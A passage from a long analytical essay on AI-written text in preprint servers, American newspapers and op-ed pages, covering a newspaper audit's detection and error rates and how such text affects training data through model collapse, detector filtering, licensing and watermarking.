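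The ban on verbatim text is harder to enforce. Cohen had warned in February that even a disclosure rule could cripple the server because it can't verify what authors claim, and that ChatGPT will "happily help authors pretend to comply". His test case would be easy to reject under the new policy, but only because it came with an honest disclosure. The same paper might get through if its author admitted only to copy-editing.

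SocArXiv moderators look for red flags, such as grand theories with fanciful equations or papers made up of many short sections and bullet points. They can put a suspicious paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human, and the policy sets no deadline for returning to it. Clarke handles suspicious stories similarly at Clarkesworld, but he reads every one, usually within a couple of weeks.

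### Rules that need no proof of authorship

Even a perfect AI detector would be of little use to arXiv, because arXiv doesn't forbid AI drafting. It wants to keep out papers that add nothing, which a detector can't identify. Restricting submissions by type avoids the question of authorship. A moderator only has to recognize a review article and ask for the acceptance letter, so nobody has to produce drafts or explain a detector's score. Endorsement doesn't depend on how a paper was written either, though getting one depends on whom the author knows.

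These rules hold back good papers along with bad ones of the same type. Suppose 300 review articles a month reach arXiv's computer science section and 60 are worth posting. The rule holds back all 60 until a journal or conference accepts them. Reading each of the 300 for twenty minutes would find most of the 60 but would take 100 hours, as long as the ordinary screening of 6,000 papers. arXiv has passed this work on to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves.

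Authors can also avoid a restriction by changing the type of paper, for example by adding a small experiment to a survey and submitting it as research. In October 2026 arXiv complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors splitting one study into several papers. Some of these authors may previously have submitted review articles.

arXiv bases its one-year ban on evidence in the text, such as nonexistent references and leftover chatbot comments, rather than on detector scores. An editor can check whether a cited paper exists, and a leftover chatbot comment is about as conclusive as the phrases that ICML hid for its reviewers. Neither proves who wrote the rest of the paper, but the ban doesn't require that proof. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026).

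Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it widely. Anna Abalkina said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* that science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". The article cites a study, co-written by arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers online. Software can check whether references exist, so arXiv could enforce this part of the rule at scale. But authors can run the same check before submitting, so the ban would catch mostly careless ones. Another critic told Nature that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this does not justify letting them post on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together.

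### The cost to newcomers and honest authors

The endorsement rule is hardest on people outside universities. A graduate student can ask a supervisor, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers, and arXiv discourages emailing large numbers of them. One such researcher published an *Open Letter* (2026) about an exchange with arXiv's support staff in January. The researcher argued that the rule puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but it is consistent with the endorsement system, which has no step for considering individual cases.

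arXiv's general answer is that people without an endorser can post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. That's true, but colleagues are less likely to find a paper on a personal website. The options also depend on affiliation. After the October 2025 change, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their review and position papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. An unaffiliated author of the same paper has no university repository to use.

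SocArXiv chose a lower barrier by requiring an ORCID profile. It says it is happy to host independent scholars, but that a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-written papers comes from them, and many don't have a profile. Creating one is free and takes a few minutes, so the requirement is a small burden for honest newcomers and determined spammers alike, and SocArXiv admits that the check isn't foolproof.

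Honest authors of restricted papers mainly lose time. Researchers who sent a position paper to NeurIPS in spring 2026 had to wait until late September for a final decision, and could then post it on arXiv as a computer science paper only if it was accepted. A delay of several months matters more for an argument about current policy than for a survey of twenty years of research.

The one-year ban applies to every listed author, so it could also punish people who did nothing careless. Under a literal reading of the rule, one invented reference could get every member of a thousand-author physics collaboration banned, though a section chair would presumably not allow it. Authors who lose an appeal against an ordinary rejection get no detailed explanation, according to arXiv's page *Appealing a moderation decision*, and section chairs rarely overrule a moderator's judgment of a paper's content.

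According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson replied to critics that outsiders don't see what arXiv rejects. That is a good reason for arXiv to publish more information, such as a sample of rejected papers and the number of first-time authors who couldn't find an endorser.

The open letter proposes letting newcomers without an endorser submit a paper provisionally, which arXiv would then review internally. If 200 people a month did this and a moderator spent twenty minutes on each paper, the work would take about 67 hours a month, a tenth of the time ordinary screening takes. But spammers would use the same route, so arXiv would probably have to limit each newcomer to one paper and verify their identity.

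## What reaches readers: an audit of American newspapers

The largest check so far on whether rules about AI text change what gets published comes from newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and seven coauthors, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The AI detector Pangram labeled 9.1% of them partly or fully AI-generated, and hardly any of those carried a disclosure.

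### Which papers and which topics

The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working news feed that software could read. About twice a week they downloaded up to 50 new articles from each. The sample excludes print-only papers and consists mostly of local and regional newspapers.

Pangram 2.0 labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning some passages looked human-written and others AI-written. An article might be mixed because a reporter asked a chatbot for two paragraphs of background, or pasted in part of a press release that someone else had generated with AI.

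| Articles | Share flagged as partly or fully AI |
|---|---|
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

Flagged articles are spread very unevenly among smaller papers. Among those with known circulation, the average paper had 8.5% of its articles flagged but the median paper only 2.9%, so a minority of small papers publish most of the AI text. Ownership explains part of this. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two chains of local papers, had rates over 15%, while Hearst's papers were under 1%. At Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports. One outlet, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names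 of invented reporters.

The high rate in other languages, mostly Spanish, might have come from papers running human-written English stories through translation software. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Of the 100 human-written ones, Pangram flagged four in Spanish. Translation more often hid AI text than created false flags, so it probably explains little of the 31%. (In Japanese, Pangram flagged 28 of the 100, which is a warning for anyone who scans Japanese submissions.)

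### Coauthors from the detector company

Pangram's founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, are among the eight authors, so the checks on the detector matter more than usual.

One check of Pangram's false-positive rate used 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, almost none of which could have involved ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five, or 0.10%, and the true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.23%. Pangram flagged 17,059 of the audit's 186,507 articles, and even at a rate of 0.23%, about 430 of those flags would be false positives.

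The audit also checked Pangram's labels against GPTZero, a detector made by a rival company with no incentive to confirm them. GPTZero flagged about four-fifths of the articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated. If that rate held across the whole sample, GPTZero would flag about 6% of all articles, even if it flagged none of the mixed ones. That is lower than Pangram's 9.1% but of the same order.

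The researchers also used Pangram to check about 20,000 pieces by ten reporters who had several flagged articles. It flagged almost nothing they published before ChatGPT and 40% of what they published in 2025, so their natural styles probably don't explain the flags. The researchers chose these ten because they seemed to be heavy users, so the 40% can't be generalized to other reporters. None of the ten disclosed using AI or replied to the researchers.

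### Errors in 41 of 100 articles

The researchers also checked facts by hand in 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found errors in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and five of the human-labeled ones, a ratio of 8.2 to 1. They counted any claim that was false or unfaithful to its source as an error, such as a made-up quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. In one article, The Advocate-Messenger wrote that it prints five days a week when it prints twice a week. In another, most of the quotations from a county board meeting did not match the transcript.

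The human group had only five errors, so the ratio is imprecise. A standard calculation puts it anywhere between about 3 and 20. The paper doesn't describe any step to keep the checkers from knowing which articles Pangram had flagged, and people look harder for mistakes where they expect them. The two groups also came from different kinds of newspaper. A newspaper with two employees and no copy-editor may use more AI and also make more mistakes for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how many errors AI added. Comparing the same newsroom's articles before and after it started using a chatbot would be a fairer test.

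Even so, people probably wrote most of the articles with errors. Out of every 1,000 articles in the sample, about 52 were fully AI-generated and 909 were human-written. At the measured rates, 21 of the AI articles and 45 of the human ones would contain an error. The AI articles, about a twentieth of the sample, would account for a third of the articles with errors, and that share would grow quickly if more papers followed Boone. But these articles date from summer 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

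### Seven disclosures in 200

The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven authors disclosed using AI. (The abstract in the ACL conference proceedings gives the figure as five out of 100.) Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed some AI use and two banned it. Because the sample included only one article per newspaper, it gave little weight to companies like Advance, which labels its many AI weather reports. The share of all flagged articles with a disclosure may therefore be higher than 3.5%.

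In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which would require news outlets to label anything "substantially composed" by generative AI, with penalties starting at $1,000. According to New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026), the bill's supporters and critics both think it would cover op-eds by outside contributors. A newspaper trade group argues that the bill violates the First Amendment and that nobody knows what "substantially" means. As of August, Governor Kathy Hochul had not taken a position.

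### Guest opinion pieces

The researchers' second dataset contains 44,803 opinion articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.1% of the 2022 articles and 3.4% of those from 2025.

In summer 2025, the AI detector flagged 4.56% of the three papers' opinion pieces and 0.71% of their other articles, a ratio of 6.4. The gap was widest at the Post (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the Times (2.94% against 1.80%). This ratio applies only within these three papers. Their opinion pages had about half the rate of the average newspaper in the larger sample, because their newsrooms use so little AI. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so only about 0.6% of all opinion pieces in the three papers were flagged as fully AI-generated.

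Regular columnists had almost no flagged pieces. Most of the 219 authors with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors, and politicians, business executives and scientists had the highest rates. Futurism suggests that occasional contributors get flagged more because they work outside the newsroom, with less oversight of how they write.

Two journalists' counts in 2026 were much higher. Albergotti scanned 310 guest essays from a month in the same three papers, and Pangram labeled 10 as AI and 40 as partly AI-generated. He was surprised to find so few, and guessed that writers avoid AI because its prose is poor and they fear embarrassment. His article attributes 12 of the 50 to the Times and 17 to the Post, which leaves 21 for the Journal, the only one of the three that permits AI drafting.

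New York Focus used the AI detector Pangram to scan 54 op-eds (43, according to Abu-Fadel) signed by state and local politicians and published since May 1 in City & State, the Albany Times Union and the New York Daily News. Pangram found undisclosed AI text in 28. Nine politicians then acknowledged that they or a coauthor had used AI, four denied it, and five couldn't say because too many people had worked on the text.

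### Why the counts don't make a trend

| Source | What Pangram scanned | Period | Fully AI | Partly AI | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper audit | 186,507 articles, mostly local | June–September 2025 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Newspaper audit | 3,420 opinion pieces, including staff columns | June–September 2025 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Albergotti | 310 guest essays in the same three papers | July–August 2026 | 3.2% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
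| New York Focus | 54 op-eds by politicians | Since May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 52% |

The figures of 5%, 16% and 52% for AI use in op-eds do not form a single trend. The last differs mainly because politicians signed the pieces, and politicians have staff who draft for them. It also comes from three New York outlets rather than three national papers, and New York Focus counted an op-ed by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez in which Pangram flagged one paragraph.

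The first two are closer, but the audit included staff columnists, who hardly ever use AI, and Albergotti left them out. If staff wrote half of the audit's opinion pieces, the rate among guests in 2025 would have been about 9%, and the increase to 16% would be smaller. The two also used different versions of Pangram and defined "AI" differently. Albergotti's label applied only to pieces with more than 80% AI-generated text, while the audit combined several of Pangram's older categories.

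The rise from 0.1% to 3.4% in the audit is a real trend, because the researchers used one detector on the same three papers throughout. According to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), they have since extended the data to June 2026 and rescored everything with Pangram 3.3, but the announcement gives no new overall share. Albergotti published his code, so anyone with access to the essays could run the same test on summer 2025.

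### Text from the newsroom and text from strangers

The rules in the earlier cases cover text that outsiders send in. Much of the AI text in the audit, such as the weather reports, comes from inside the newspaper, where the editor who is supposed to check it may also have asked for it.

CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes how reporters at Cleveland.com send notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into articles. The specialist and the reporter then check the result, especially the quotations, which the model most often gets wrong. The paper's managers say that reporters publish as many stories as before and gain an extra day a week for reporting, and that no AI error has reached print. Articles carry only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did little more than forward a press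 release. The editor, Chris Quinn, sees no need to label the use of AI, which he compares to the paper's undisclosed use of Microsoft Excel.

The Excel comparison has the same weakness as Druckenmiller's calculator comparison, because Excel doesn't choose the words. But an editor at Cleveland.com can check a draft against the notes of a reporter he employs, which an opinion editor can't do with a stranger's essay. For newsroom text, the useful question is whether anyone checked the draft against the notes.

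Outsiders' AI-written text also reaches readers through quotations in news stories. The researchers ran quotations of about 50 words or more through Pangram separately, and it flagged AI-written quotations in 3.4% of the articles that otherwise looked human. The Calexico Chronicle, for instance, ran one about a school grant in a story that Pangram classified as human-written. A press officer probably generated it, perhaps without the reporter's knowledge, so rules for freelancers and op-ed contributors would not have caught it.

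### Do opinions become more alike?

AI measurably makes wording more alike, since estimates of AI use in journals depend on the adjectives that models favor. The newspaper audit includes examples of reporters whose writing became vaguer. In February 2023, one reporter described shop owners who "hang their hat" on keeping money in Black neighborhoods. In November, a flagged article by the same reporter on the same theme opened with a national spending figure and referred to "immense potential for community growth".

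The counts above can't show whether the arguments in newspapers are converging, because people can use the same phrases to defend different positions. Convergence seems plausible when contributors ask a chatbot for reasons as well as sentences, and less so when the positions are their own. City Council member Frank Morano, for example, told New York Focus that the positions in his op-ed on legalizing bodega cats were "100 percent" his. An experiment could test for convergence by asking several hundred people to argue about a local tax, giving half of them a chatbot, and counting the distinct arguments each half produced.

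The audit cites a 2018 study in which single op-eds had lasting effects on readers' opinions, and 2025 experiments in which language models persuaded people better than paid human persuaders did. If widely used models share a slant, it could spread through many bylines and influence readers. This is a conjecture based on those two findings, and the newspaper counts did not measure slant.

### What a label does to trust

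Mohit Iyyer, the audit's senior author, said in the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that "as a reader, you generally don't have a way to know" whether news or opinion comes from a person or from AI. Labeling is the obvious remedy, but the evidence suggests that it lowers readers' trust. Two 2025 studies cited in the audit found that people considered news less credible when told that a machine had written it. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news made jointly by AI and journalists.

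A newspaper that labels AI use honestly loses credibility to a competitor that doesn't, which probably helps explain the seven disclosures in 200. A law like New York's would remove the competitor's advantage if officials could enforce it. But five New York politicians would have answered "I don't know" if an editor had asked them about AI.

Labels may also do less than their supporters hope. The audit cites a 2025 experiment in which labeling a message as AI-written did little to reduce its persuasiveness. Readers may trust a labeled op-ed less and still agree with it. They can learn from a label how a text was written, which most Americans in a Pew survey said they wanted to know, but the label may not protect them from a bad argument.

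### Who gets a voice

Kennedy, drawing on the historian Michael Socolow, recalls that The New York Times created its op-ed page to give members of the community a voice. Chatbots could help with that, as some of the politicians' explanations for using them suggest. Council member Julie Won, an immigrant who speaks English as a second language, had AI suggest edits to a piece about her campaign for Congress. Assembly member Landon Dais's small office used it to cut more than 800 words at the Daily News's request.

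The opinion writers flagged in the audit included senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel laureates. In published op-eds, measured AI use is highest among people who could already get into print. The data don't measure how many unknown writers had AI-assisted essays rejected, or how many were published for the first time because of a chatbot. An editor could find out by comparing the share of first-time contributors before and after 2022, among both submissions and published pieces. Because the number of slots is fixed, newcomers compete for them with senators whose staff can now draft five op-eds in a morning. Lawmakers' offices are adopting the tools quickly. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot last year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and staff use chatbots for speeches and news releases. *Did AI write that speech?* (Fanning, 2026)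 reports on a New York bill that would require legislators to disclose AI use in their floor speeches.

### One sponsor, many bylines

The clearest evidence that one sponsor can appear as several writers is the Iranian operation that placed articles on Antiwar.com under false names. That case does not show how often this happens. Cases in which a lobbying firm drafts op-eds for fifty real business owners would be even harder to count, because each owner exists and agrees with the text.

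In the newspaper audit, researchers grouped 16,580 articles that closely resembled another article in the sample. Pangram flagged 3.1% of the nearly exact copies, which mostly came from news agencies such as the Associated Press, and 14.3% of the looser matches, which had similar content but different wording. Newspaper chains may be having chatbots reword shared stories, or AI weather reports may simply resemble each other, but the researchers tested neither explanation. Opinion editors could use the same comparison to look for a single campaign behind submissions signed by different people, if several papers agreed to pool their submissions before publishing them. A search for copied sentences would miss a campaign whose sponsor had asked a chatbot for fifty differently worded versions.

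### The cost to people who write their own work

After New York Focus sent its questions, City & State added notes to the five articles whose writers had admitted using AI. Its opinion editor, Peter Sterne, said the magazine, which had relied on an honor system, would scan every op-ed from then on. The Times Union's opinion editor, Akum Norder, said she hadn't suspected the Albany mayor's op-ed because an early draft had punctuation errors and the piece read like four earlier ones from the mayor. If editors stop treating typos and a familiar style as evidence that a person wrote a piece, they will have to question more writers, including honest ones.

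The number of people falsely accused is harder to measure than the amount of AI text that gets through. At the error rate the audit found on older opinion pieces, its detector would wrongly flag about 170 of the roughly 169,000 human-written news articles. Those errors barely affect the overall result, but they would seriously harm the reporters who wrote the articles if someone publicly named them as cheats. Readers who make accusations online may also use much less accurate detectors. Futurism mentions one that rated a passage from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* 100% AI-generated.

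The researchers seem aware that their results could be used to accuse individual writers. They warned that a flag proves neither authorship nor misconduct, and they left the ten reporters unnamed. When they released the larger dataset in June 2026, they replaced every byline with an alias so that others could study how a writer's AI use changes over the years without being given the writer's name.

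## Published text as training data for AI models

AI developers train language models on newspapers, books and journals, so an article that a chatbot drafted this year may help train a new model next year. Ma lists AI training data among the systems that plausible but unreliable papers contaminate. Developers can rarely tell which texts were drafted by AI and should be left out, because publishers seldom label them and, as He and Bu found, researchers rarely disclose AI writing.

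### Why developers want edited text

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. Most of it comes from uncurated web pages, so developers give extra weight to curated text. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that training went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of a much larger web crawl. Books offer long, coherent stories and arguments, journals offer specialist knowledge, and newspapers report recent events.

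Developers who favor published text for training assume that a person wrote it and that someone competent checked it, but either assumption can be wrong. Human authorship matters mostly for variety, since the writing of thousands of people varies more than thousands of answers from one chatbot, while checking matters mostly for accuracy.

| What happened | Did a person write it? | Did someone check it? |
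|---|---|---|
| Science fiction magazines chose AI-written stories on merit | No | Yes, for quality |
| Cleveland.com had a model turn reporters' notes into articles | No | Yes, against the notes |
| Local newspapers printed AI articles with invented quotations | No | Not well enough |
| A reviewer pasted in a chatbot's review of a researcher's own paper | Yes | Not the reviewer |
| Wired skipped its usual fact-check of Margaux Blanchard's story | Probably not | No |

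Software that looks for AI text can't help with the fourth case, because a person did write the paper.

### Model collapse

When developers train a model on the output of an earlier model and repeat this over several generations, the results tend to lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from those articles. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points.

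When models are trained on other models' output, rare words and facts disappear first. If a word makes up a share p of all text, the chance that a sample of M words omits it is (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in a million words is missing from 37% of million-word samples, but from only 0.005% of ten-million-word samples. A model trained on a sample without the word won't produce it, so the word will also be missing from training data taken from that model's output.

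Shumailov and colleagues' experiment probably overstated the danger because it generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to produce repetitive prose. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared beam search with the random sampling that chatbots normally use. Over nine generations, one small model's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, but only to 15 with plain random sampling. Another model deteriorated under every method, though less with random sampling.

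The experiment also discarded the human text after the first generation. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse did not occur when synthetic text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. This is closer to what developers do, since they keep older web text when they train new models.

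Synthetic text can still harm a model when it accumulates alongside real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a finding that too much synthetic text leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Suppose more human text would cut a model's error rate from 10% to 5%, but mixing in synthetic text holds it at 8%. The model has collapsed if the term means any loss compared with human data, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

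Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect models trained on growing collections of real and synthetic text to decline catastrophically. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they say nobody knows how much. This loss could particularly harm minority groups.

### New text and changing facts

Later work has measured how well fresh human text prevents this loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained very simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, using 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation. After twelve generations of training only on model output, the training text had 20% as many of the book's rarer words as at the start. The figure was 49% when 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, and 75% when 30% did. Keeping the text of every past generation preserved all the rarer words.

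Fresh text matters even more when facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, trained a small language model on where each one lived, and moved some of them between model generations. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the training text was up to date, the model gave an outdated city for 8% of people if each generation restarted from the same original model, and for 21% if each continued from the previous one. Models trained entirely on current text gave outdated cities for at most 3%.

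News is valuable to AI developers partly because it reports recent changes. If an editor has a chatbot write background paragraphs from its training data and publishes them under a current date, developers may mistake old information for new. Reporters can avoid most of this problem by giving the chatbot current notes.

### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, partly because new human writing is in short supply. According to *The Collapse of GPT* in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of new text between 2026 and 2032. Another reason is that developers can generate exactly what they need, such as worked mathematics problems, and throw out wrong answers.

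A developer who generates text knows which model wrote it, can check it and can decide how much to use. The source matters because, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model, an AI model that learns only from another's output doesn't collapse if the other learned from stable sources. Collapse comes from data whose errors keep growing as models learn from one another.

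AI text in a newspaper archive may be just as good, but the developer doesn't know its source or how carefully anyone checked it. The archive may also contain many versions of the same article, since newspaper chains share stories. Developers therefore worry about text that nobody labeled or checked, rather than synthetic text as such.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects one million documents, 100,000 of them AI-written, and removes everything a detector flags. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the 900,000 human-written documents.

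| | Catches 50% of AI text | Catches 90% | Catches 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI documents left | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Human documents wrongly removed | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Documents left in total | 949,100 | 909,100 | 902,100 |
| AI share of what is left | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Even the best of these filters would leave too much AI text if the 0.1% result in *Context Collapse* applied directly. But the proof concerns simplified models and assumes that the synthetic text is worse than the human text it is mixed with. In practice, the harm probably depends on what the remaining AI documents are like.

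An AI detector scores each document by how much it resembles AI writing, and the filter removes those with high scores. The AI documents that remain are therefore the ones that scored as most like human writing, not a random sample. They may come from a model newer than the detector, from a request to imitate a particular author, or from a person who rewrote much of a chatbot's draft. Scanning the collection again with the same detector would find nothing, because every remaining document has already passed.

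The filter partly helps variety, because it removes the AI texts with the most obvious habits. It doesn't improve accuracy, because a detector doesn't check facts, and a convincing article passes as easily with an invented quotation as without one. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *SynthSentry* that the AI text a developer misses is the text that reads well.

The 900 lost human documents are the ones that most resemble AI writing, so a detector that struggles with poetry or legal forms will mostly remove those kinds of text. SynthSentry is designed to reduce this problem by scoring batches of documents on their vocabulary, their use of rare phrases and how predictable they are to several small models. With a simple threshold, it flagged clean text four times as often as intended, but a better method of setting the threshold brought the rate close to the target.

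Myakala and colleagues also measured whether the contamination made models less accurate. It didn't at their small scale, so they couldn't show that removing it helped. But removing more text than was contaminated risked losing useful data, so a developer who filters too aggressively could end up with a worse model than one who doesn't filter at all.

Drayson and colleagues kept suspicious documents in the collection but made those that looked human more likely to be drawn at random for training. This prevented collapse in both of their small models. When half of the available text was human, it did better than a perfect filter that removed all AI text. However, they drew 50% more documents than the collection contained, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Their detector was right 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but 86% of the time on new subjects and an unfamiliar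 model.

### Older text and better sources

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human-written, and a dated archive copy shows that a text is that old. Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading developers have already collected it. But the supply is fixed and contains no news from the past four years. Le's experiment with changing addresses suggests what happens to a model that relies too much on old information.

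For newer text, developers can choose their sources. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The study used two detectors and corrected for their errors. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year. The table shows the estimates and what would be left after filtering with the example detector that catches 90% of AI text.

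| Pages | AI share in August 2026 | AI share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| .gov sites | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| .com sites | 29.5% | 4.0% |

Filtering .com pages would still leave more than six times as much AI text as filtering .gov pages, so both choosing sources and filtering them works better than doing either alone. The same applies to newspapers, since large papers publish much less AI text than small ones.

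But developers lose variety if they use only the safest sources. The least-linked sites include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. Visokay and colleagues found that this group and the next least-linked group together hold about 70% of the pages. Writing on a subject like rabbit breeding in Sweden probably isn't on a government website, so a model trained mostly on official and institutional prose might lose the same unusual words and facts that filtering was supposed to protect.

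### What a license can promise

Developers can also buy text. OpenAI, for example, signed licensing deals with the Associated Press in 2023 and with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, in 2024. Other publishers have gone to court. The newspaper group Advance Local Media sued the AI company Cohere in February 2025 over training on its articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* notes the irony that Advance's papers publish a lot of AI text.

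A license could include a warranty, a legally binding promise that people wrote the text. The publisher would normally get the same promise from its authors, so the developer would rely on promises that perhaps nobody had checked. Even an honest promise could be false. If Mia Ballard's account of *Shy Girl* is true, Hachette could have passed on to a developer a false promise that she had made in good faith.

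Many publishers also couldn't honestly promise that people wrote all their articles. The Journal can't promise it for op-eds, because it lets outside contributors draft with AI. At the audit's average rate, 100,000 recent newspaper articles would include about 9,100 with AI text. A careful publisher that knew this would refuse to sign a warranty or ask to exclude some articles, so developers who pay extra for warranties without testing them may end up buying from careless publishers that sign anyway.

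For a few hundred dollars, developers could test a publisher's warranty by scanning a random sample of 1,000 articles with Pangram. If the publisher promised that at most 1% of its articles contained AI text, about ten flagged articles would be consistent with that promise, but ninety would not.

Publishers could license their records of how articles were produced, which AI developers can't get by copying a website. These records would be more useful than a general promise. Publishers know which articles came from a news agency, which ones their own software wrote, and who edited the rest. Many also keep the version that the author first submitted. Cleveland.com could deliver its AI-written articles with the reporters' notes, so that a developer could train on either or both.

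License fees could also help pay for new reporting. Le models a population in which people either find out facts for themselves, at some cost, or ask an AI model that learns from what everyone writes. As more people ask the AI model, fewer write anything new and its accuracy falls. People stop switching to it when asking is no better than finding out for themselves. If finding out costs 30% of the value of a correct answer, the AI model ends up right 70% of the time.

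In the same model, if fees to reporters cut that cost to 10%, the AI would be right 90% of the time. That would require the share of its training text from people who had found things out to rise from about 12% to 47%, assuming 5% of facts change with each new model. Real reporters have other reasons to work, and Le hasn't tested the model on real users. Le also finds a cheaper remedy. If people can check an answer for 5% of its value and look up the fact when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%.

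### Records of human authorship

Authors can also label human-written work instead of leaving developers to detect AI-written work. A developer could give extra weight to books with the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, but only a few thousand titles are certified, while authors self-publish millions each year. Like a warranty, the mark also relies on the author's word. If developers paid more for certified books, people would have a stronger reason to certify AI-written ones.

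Version histories are better evidence than a signature, but they are private, and a publisher would need each author's permission to share them. Faking a version history takes time, which would discourage people who produce hundreds of books but might not discourage someone with one valuable manuscript.

Anthropic has announced an invisible watermark for Claude's text. If Anthropic let AI developers check for it, they could exclude that text from training data without guessing. The watermark wouldn't identify text from other companies' models, and it might not survive thorough rewriting. Developers who filtered by it would also discard carefully edited articles along with careless ones, because it can't show whether anyone checked the text.

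### Research that needs human text

Researchers who study language or build detectors need text that they know people wrote, and they mostly use text from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimated their detectors' false positives by assuming that web pages from before 2022 contained very little AI text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays from 2021 to study what happens when a language model revises someone's writing. It found large changes in content and meaning, even though the model was following feedback that people had written.

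Published text becomes less useful for training AI detectors as language changes. If people pick up "delve" from chatbots and use it in essays they write without AI, a detector trained on human writing from 2021 might treat the word as a sign of AI. If developers retrained the detector on recent essays from the internet, some of the examples labeled human would be AI-written, and the detector would learn to classify AI text as human. Editors relying on such detectors could reject honest authors' work or accept dishonest authors' work.

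Le's own work shows how easily researchers can treat recent text as human-written. One experiment used 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from January 2023 to October 2026 as fresh human writing. Researchers in that field are among the most likely to use chatbots, so some of the abstracts were presumably AI-written. That may have affected the comparison between models trained on fresh text and those trained partly on synthetic text, though the experiment can't show by how much.

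Researchers can still collect new human writing by watching people write it. If 10,000 people each wrote for half an hour without a chatbot, that would take 5,000 hours, plus supervision. A university consortium could afford this, but the collection would be far too small to train a large language model. It also wouldn't show how people write novels or research papers, which take months.

Such a project could show changes that word counts miss. In a separate study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays with varying amounts of help from language models. Extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no position on the question. If opinion pages filled with such essays, models that learn from those pages would be trained on fewer examples of people arguing for a position, even if every sentence were accurate.

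### Can editors do the filtering?

Some people think developers needn't care who wrote a published text, because editors have already picked the best of what they received. On this view, a good AI-written article is good training data, and an editor would have rejected a bad one. If this is right, existing gatekeeping at magazines and journals would solve much of the problem of AI-written text in training data, with no extra work from developers.

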